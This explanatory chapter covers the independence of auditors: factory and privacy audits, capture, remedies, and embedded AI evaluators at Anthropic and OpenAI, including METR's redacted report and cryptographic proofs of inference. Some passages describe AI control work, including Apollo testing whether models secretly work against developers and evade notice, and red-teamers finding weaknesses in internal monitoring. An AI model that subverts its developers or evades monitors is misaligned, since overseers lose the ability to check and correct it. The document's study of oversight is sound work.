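Gujarat's auditors invented numbers, but auditors can also underreport problems by failing to look for them or by excusing the ones they find. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbade, had trapped some of the workers.

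Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite that fire as a reason to study the inspectors themselves. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which one large auditing firm checked whether nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries followed multinational buyers' labour rules. They compared audits of the same factory, allowing for how many it had already had, to estimate how the number of reported violations varied with who did the audit and who paid for it. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

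| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

Teams with a more experienced member also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference.

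Nobody re-inspected these factories to find what auditors missed, so the study measures only what they reported. But the auditing firm assigned auditors largely by language and availability, so there is little reason to think factories were better run when a familiar auditor came. The finding about payment is less certain because nobody assigned the payer at random.

An 8% difference is small compared with the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the audits were done for the buyers, who decided which factories to audit, even when a supplier paid. A signatory of the White House accord will have more control over its audit than either kind of factory had. It chooses and pays the auditor, and the findings go to its own board, whereas a Gujarat plant's audit also went to the regulator.

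### PwC's assessments of Facebook

A company can also influence an audit by deciding what the auditor examines. In 2012 Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook Inc* (2012), the order required the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent auditor examine its privacy practices every two years for the next twenty years. An FTC official said at the time that the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp" a company's procedures.

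Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its auditor, the Daily Herald reports. It also chose the type of audit. According to Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, both picked an "attestation". In an attestation, the company's managers make assertions about their privacy programme, and the auditor gives an opinion based on those assertions. Google made seven assertions, including that it had a written programme and employees who worked on it. A security expert quoted by Gray says that an assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor doing a more thorough audit tries to set up an account with a weak one.

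According to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica improperly collected data on Facebook users, eventually estimated at 87 million people, from 2014 to 2016. Facebook knew of this in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. PwC based this opinion on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion".

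PwC answered the question that Facebook had set, which is a simpler explanation for its opinion than leniency toward a client it wanted to keep. PwC may have been lenient, but the public record does not show that. A firm drawn by lot and paid from a pool could have given the same opinion if it had accepted the same terms. In Gujarat, where the reforms worked, auditors already had a fixed list of pollutants to measure and a legal limit for each.

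In 2019 the US government accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order by, among other things, misrepresenting what information it made available to third parties. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. The new terms, in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), still let Facebook select its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, but they limit its influence in other ways:

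- Facebook cannot appoint or remove an assessor without the consent of a committee of independent directors, who also meet the assessor every quarter without managers present.
- No finding may rely primarily on managers' assertions. The assessor has to identify the evidence and explain why it is sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor.
- The assessor cannot refuse to give the FTC its documents on grounds of confidentiality.

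In 2023 the FTC said that the independent assessor, working under the new terms, had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Meta (formerly Facebook). FTC staff thought them serious and numerous enough to present "substantial risks to the public". An assessor can evidently criticise the company that selected it, but the new terms may not fully explain this criticism, since the FTC was also watching Meta more closely after a record penalty. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) points out that the FTC blacked out so much of the public document that readers could not tell what the gaps were.

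William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap." Having the audited company find and hire the assessor saves the government money, but the government loses control over the result.

### Capture, and the example of bank supervisors

*Capture* happens when overseers come to share the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. Money and friendship can both cause it. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which prompted Maurice Chiodo to warn that auditors may grow too friendly with staff. He told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Friday night, until the people they should criticise are "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute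 recipe for cultural capture".

The 4% fall in violations when an auditor returns to a factory gives some support to this worry. Short and colleagues suggest friendship as one explanation, but also a more innocent one, that returning auditors tend to look where they looked before. No one has measured the effect of sharing an office with AI developers for a year, which could be much larger than 4%. But an evaluator who works in the office may hear about a rushed test that a visitor would never learn of, so the arrangement could reveal more problems even if it makes evaluators somewhat more lenient.

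An AI evaluator can also depend on a company for access, even if it takes no money from the company and doesn't like its staff. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have let evaluators in voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not get to see the next model. A Gujarat plant, by contrast, was legally required to have an auditor. It could switch auditors, but it risked closure if it refused to be audited.

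Bank supervision shows how much an auditor's independence depends on who employs the auditor. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks for long periods, and are presumably as likely as anyone else to become friends with the people around them. But a government agency hires them, pays them and decides which bank they go to. The law entitles them to see the bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of these agencies, gets most of its income from fees that banks must pay. Industry money does less harm when no single company can withhold it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has similar protection because the utilities fund it together, though joint funding does not stop an institute from going easy on the industry as a whole.

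Government inspectors can also be lenient. Short and colleagues cite research in which inspectors who had continuing relationships with firms gave them the benefit of the doubt and imposed milder penalties. Examiners were inside the big banks before 2008 and did not prevent the financial crisis. Still, a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the examiner's conclusions, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators in can end their evaluation unless a contract or a law prevents it.

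### Remedies

People in the auditing business tend to propose accreditation as the remedy. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, points out that the White House accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor and has no rule on conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then take a contract to judge them. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and have someone independent review the quality of their work. The finding on training suggests that qualifications matter, but Gujarat's auditors had certificates too. Accreditation keeps out people who cannot do the work, but to keep the rest honest, someone has to repeat some of their checks and be able to withdraw their certificates.

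In an AI version of re-measurement, a second team would rerun, say, a fifth of the auditor's tests and read the same logs. This should work well for matters of fact, such as whether a test took place before a launch. It would work less well for judgements of danger, because two honest experts may differ, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team could reward conventional opinions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that may suit AI better, in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For example, a developer and an oversight body could agree to switch off a safeguard in one test version of a model without telling the auditor.

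Rotation has a mixed record. Gujarat's three-year limit did not help much, presumably because an auditor who had to leave one plant still wanted work from others. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors, which addresses their familiarity with the company but not their financial incentives. Another drawback of rotation is that a new auditor might need months to understand an AI company's systems. Replacing a third of the team each year would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole firm.

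Bans on owning shares address a simpler, financial conflict. An auditor with $2 million of a developer's stock loses $100,000 if a harsh report lowers the share price by 5%. A ban doesn't address the conflict of an auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year, so Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Both rules shrink the supply of auditors, which is already small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI.

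The condition for keeping a promise, *p* × *L* > *S*, shows a practical limit to making auditors liable for careless reports. Suppose an auditor would lose $5 million of future business (*S*) by reporting a serious fault. If there is a 2% chance (*p*) that anyone will discover it kept quiet, the penalty (*L*) must exceed $250 million to outweigh that loss, which is more than a small non-profit evaluator could ever pay. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty need only exceed $25 million. Frequent checks are therefore more effective than enormous penalties, which might also frighten away good auditors. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover only auditors who follow established good practice.

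Pooled fees and random assignment address the conflict of interest most directly. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, large customers and insurers, but do not yet recommend one because there is so little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports, but only about losses they would have to cover. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. A levy avoids that problem if the companies that pay it do not control how the money is spent.

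Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI has a handful of specialised evaluators, several of which cover only one kind of risk. Developers would also object to revealing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they did not choose. An oversight body could partly address both problems by vetting a short list of auditors in advance and letting a developer reject one for a stated reason. In the example with five firms, rejecting a strict firm would raise a developer's chance of a clean report only from 20% to 25%.

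The accord's signatories could do this without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body draw the auditors. Taking part would also be a more informative signal than hiring an auditor they chose themselves.

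## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive published an essay on frontier AI development (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls on every frontier developer to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within a company with access close to that of its employees. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei gave METR, the non-profit that investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, as an example of a suitable team. He said Anthropic would start giving evaluators a permanent place at once, whether or not its rivals did the same.

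Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the promised evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Explaining why he wanted them, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's reports already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

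Accounts of Sam Altman's response differ slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, writes that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that he said he supported the idea. A pledge commits a company to much more than a statement of support does, so the difference affects how harshly to judge what OpenAI did two months later.

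Amodei's promise did better than most on the four tests of a checkable promise. It named the kind of body that would do the checking, and anyone can see whether evaluators publish reports. But "employee-like" is vague because employees' access varies widely, and he stated no penalty for breaking the promise.

### From a veto to a redaction right

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, but METR conducted it under one of its older review agreements with Anthropic. The agreement let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto all of it. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and after its comments the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but kept all their conclusions.

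That is more reassuring about this review than about reviews in general. If Anthropic had vetoed a review, the public might never have heard of it. Reviewers who know the company can veto a review may also soften a draft before the company sees it, and it would still be true that the company cut nothing.

The new terms were better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. The company wrote that evaluators should be experts in frontier models and should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

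METR took no payment for its first assessment under this closer arrangement. It did accept free tokens, the units by which AI companies bill for their models, and used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic kept a *redaction right*, the contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

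METR's right to disclose redactions is very valuable. METR drew its conclusions from everything it saw, so a redaction could not turn a bad finding into a good one. The redactions kept readers from checking the reasoning, but readers knew this. Whether this arrangement keeps the promise of publication "without Anthropic's editorial control", in Nolan's words, depends on whether findings include the evidence for them. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence.

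### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work and forecasts of how a future model would score.

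METR called this access unprecedented, and Brinsa reports that it exceeded METR's expectations. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It relied on scores recorded by Anthropic to assess those models' abilities.

The assessment was narrower than the job Amodei had described. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase was due to AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models might progress too fast for anyone to check its work. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

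The part of this estimate that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The method is fairly simple:

1. Each model gets a score on the index.
2. Each score gets a date. For a model that Anthropic never released, the date on which most of its employees could use it puts the model on the same timeline as the others.
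3. METR compares how fast the scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores of its unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one large jump and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that this had happened.

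### METR's doubts

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the result look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

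METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A fairly slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper.

METR's finding covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani, METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. An AI system could become much better at writing and running experiments without becoming better at choosing which ones to run.

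METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration, but was less sure what had caused it. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One member of Anthropic's staff named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though writing code faster doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for a training run to finish. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

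The METR team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Publishing such disagreements gives readers some protection against false confidence. It also makes them want to know why most of the team settled on "about twice" when the benchmark data allowed anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted from the report "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR was free to say this and to share those conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

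METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further. The pace may therefore keep rising after the doubling, or soon level off if METR is wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. This loss is especially serious because outside economists and engineers cannot check the analysis for mistakes.

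METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts would be most useful in this situation, because they might interpret the same figures differently. Brinsa quotes METR's acknowledgement that its readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

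Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which is a serious concern, especially for anyone who agrees with Amodei that the industry should slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive counted, since both would lead to the same cuts.

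METR reported the reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on X but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a fuller version the company kept private. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

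The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

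The public statement that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2" was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for not using that wording, because it would not have shown rivals how to go faster. Chan and Huamani quote METR's overall conclusion that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

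In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about how close those models were to Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of 2 in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. The model abilities it covers count as dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold,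 and Cotra thinks it already has. Although she works for METR, she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material, so she had to argue from the public text.

The dispute depends partly on what the current pace is compared with. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 times becomes about 1.6 times by the policy's measure. The second condition is also open to interpretation. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold if AI alone must double the pace, but it would have if AI must only cause most of a doubling. Outsiders cannot settle the question of pace because the evidence is withheld, and Anthropic decides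 how to interpret the second condition.

### Parliament asks to see the evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and asked what the redactions were based on. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers.

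White said, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." She called this a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing.

Her reason is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to anyone at all. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, and Anthropic had already shown the material to METR. White did not discuss whether a few members or an expert adviser could read the report under similar conditions. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, since every extra reader adds to the risk. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, according to its list of updates. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

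The committee's request was a modest test of what outsiders can get from a voluntary arrangement. Byrne asked on behalf of an elected legislature, but Anthropic was free to refuse. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would compel the company to answer.

After the refusal, the public can examine some parts of METR's case and has to take the others on trust:

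| Claim | What outsiders can examine | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | METR's method and its alternative estimates | Anthropic, for the scores of unreleased models |
| Models are improving about twice as fast overall | The benchmark part of the case | METR, for its reading of the redacted evidence |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | METR's reasons for doubt | METR, for a guess that draws partly on interviews |
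| No bottleneck is in sight | The conclusion alone | METR |
| METR saw what it needed to see | METR's list of the data it received | Anthropic, which could decline requests |
| The redactions protect only sensitive information | METR's table of what it could and could not discuss | Anthropic, for its motives |

Before the assessment, most entries in the last column would have been "Anthropic." Readers now have a second party to trust, which owns no shares in the company and has its own reputation to protect. This is an improvement, but people outside METR still cannot verify the claims because they cannot see the evidence. The first and fifth rows are the weakest, because METR could not have known about a file that nobody showed it, and it did not run the unreleased models. There is no sign that Anthropic falsified a score or hid a file.

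### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also plans for METR to test its systems for monitoring models.
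- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.
- Transluce is the fourth.

Each assessor gets access "based on what each evaluation needs". That may include source code, training data, copies of models saved partway through training, and conversations with researchers. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose well and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but he argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of keeping its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which looked to Mowshowitz like a retreat to the weaker of two commitments. He hopes the first phase will lead to the stronger one, and he reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

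Access granted for a set purpose limits what an assessor can investigate. An employee who hears something odd at lunch can look into it, but an assessor with permission to study one training run may have no right to. METR will set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run, but it could miss a fault in a smaller one.

OpenAI's approach also has the advantage that Apollo will assess four specific claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. In criticising AI audits, Cotra complained that companies make few claims precise enough to be true or false. These four are more precise than most, and a single incident in the logs could disprove the third. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess.

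The publication rules differ in ways that matter as much as the access:

| | METR's review of 20 October (Anthropic) | METR's assessment of 5 November (Anthropic) | Apollo's assessment (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | Internal risk report | Internal data and staff interviews | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company may remove | Any part, or the whole review | Any non-public information | Confidential information, on request, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
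| What the evaluator may disclose about it | That Anthropic removed nothing | That Anthropic removed evidence, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but conversations are often the only way to learn about things that leave no record. Suppose three engineers told Apollo that managers had cut a week of safety tests to meet a launch date. If nobody had written this down, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers might not learn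 what it was.

Goodfire's work is hard to count as outside verification because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should still know about OpenAI's interest in buying it.

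### Is METR independent enough?

Some critics object to companies choosing their own evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. On this view, even an excellent evaluator does not solve the problem if the company selects it, controls what it may see and can dismiss it. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, do not depend on a bank's goodwill in this way.

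METR also has ties to the companies. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it and supplied access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Without access, it could not do its most important work. This looks like a mild form of the operational dependence that Anthropic says an evaluator should avoid.

METR also has an older, personal connection to Anthropic. It began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023. The connection is too indirect to show that anyone influenced METR's findings, but it does show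 that AI companies and their evaluators come from a small circle.

METR's main answer is that it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. With that much money, it can afford to lose free tokens. It also works with several developers, so it can survive a dispute with one of them more easily than a specialist with a single client could.

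METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May METR (2026) wrote of the research section in Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people, badly framed questions and answers too coarse to reveal much about risk. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it greater access later that year. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

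These criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than its headline finding in November is. A company that is about to sell shares has little reason to suppress news that its products are improving twice as fast, even though that news alarms people who worry about safety. METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration was less welcome. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was at least not reporting what it already believed.

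None of these findings harmed Anthropic much, however. A finding that forced it to cancel a launch would do far more harm and give it a strong reason to end the arrangement or redact more heavily. The public promise gives it some reason not to, because people would notice if METR left. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that a law on frontier AI should require embedded evaluators, in which case companies might no longer be able to choose whether to admit them.

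## What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

Anthropic would not let outsiders check METR's evidence because anyone who read it might learn how to speed up AI research. For some claims, cryptography avoids this problem by letting a company prove a fact about a document or computation without revealing the document or the secret part of the computation.

### Sealing a document with a hash

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes this to ef537f25. Anyone can compute the hash of a text quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash without guessing it. A company can therefore publish a hash as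 a *commitment* to a policy or test plan that it wants to keep secret for now.

Suppose a developer will ask a model 200 questions about biological weapons and wants to fix the pass mark in advance without revealing it.

1. The developer writes, "The model fails if it gives useful help on more than 5 of the 200 questions."
2. It adds a long random number to the text. Otherwise anyone who guessed the wording could hash all 201 versions, with pass marks from 0 to 200, and see which one matched.
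3. It publishes the hash, and an independent service signs the hash together with the date.
4. It runs the test, and the model gives useful help on 9 questions.
5. It reveals the text and the random number. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash. If the developer has changed the 5 to a 10, the two will not match.

The match proves that the text existed by the signed date and has not changed since. It does not prove that 5 was a sensible pass mark, that the developer ran the test honestly, or that this was the only plan. The developer could have sealed four plans, with pass marks of 5, 10, 20 and 40, and opened only one. To prevent this, an auditor could require the developer to enter every plan in one public register and eventually open them all.

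Tampering with a register can be detected if each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to alter all the later ones too, and people who had kept a recent hash would notice. Companies could protect the change logs of their safety policies this way. Anthropic could also easily publish the hash of METR's unredacted report. A court or parliamentary committee that later obtained the report could then confirm that nobody had edited it since the hash was published.

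A company can also commit to a million records with a single hash by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To show later that a particular record was among them, it needs to reveal only that record and about 20 hashes. OpenAI could have committed to its records of chip use this way every quarter, and an auditor could later have sampled them to check how much computing power the Superalignment team got. This would have stopped anyone from rewriting the records undetected after the team complained, but it would not have exposed records that were false from the start.

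### Proving which model wrote a reply

A developer can commit to a model's weights as easily as to a document, but the commitment does not show that the developer uses those weights to answer customers. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show this by proving that the committed weights produce a particular reply when given a particular prompt. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data.

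Checking the proof has to be much easier than running the model, and randomness makes that possible. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies table A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by table B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the provider claims (4, 4) and (10, 9). Instead of redoing the multiplication, a checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2:

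1. B times (1, 2) is (2, 5), and A times (2, 5) is (12, 26).
2. The claimed product times (1, 2) is (12, 28).
3. The results differ, so the claim is false.

This saves no work for such small tables. For tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications and the check takes about 300 million. If the checker picks each random number from a range of two billion, a false product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

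Proofs for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind. The prover commits to the intermediate results of its calculation and then derives the random numbers from a hash of those commitments, so it cannot choose numbers that suit it. To hide the weights, it also mixes in random values that cancel out in the checks.

### From image classifiers to a 400-billion-parameter model

Daniel Kang and co-authors applied this idea to audits in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In their system, ZKAudit, a developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the data, such as whether it contains a particular copyrighted work. The developer computes the answer privately and proves it is correct. The system keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture.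 Kang and co-authors demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

Language models were much harder. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

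Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November with co-authors from several universities and companies, introduced FlashProve, a much faster system. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that just one other system had produced a proof for this model before, and that it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about a minute for one request of that length, and is more efficient when it proves many at once. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and that the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

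Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system from the same month that proves more about each reply but does not hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | About 44 tokens a second, for 4,096 tokens |
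| Cost compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |

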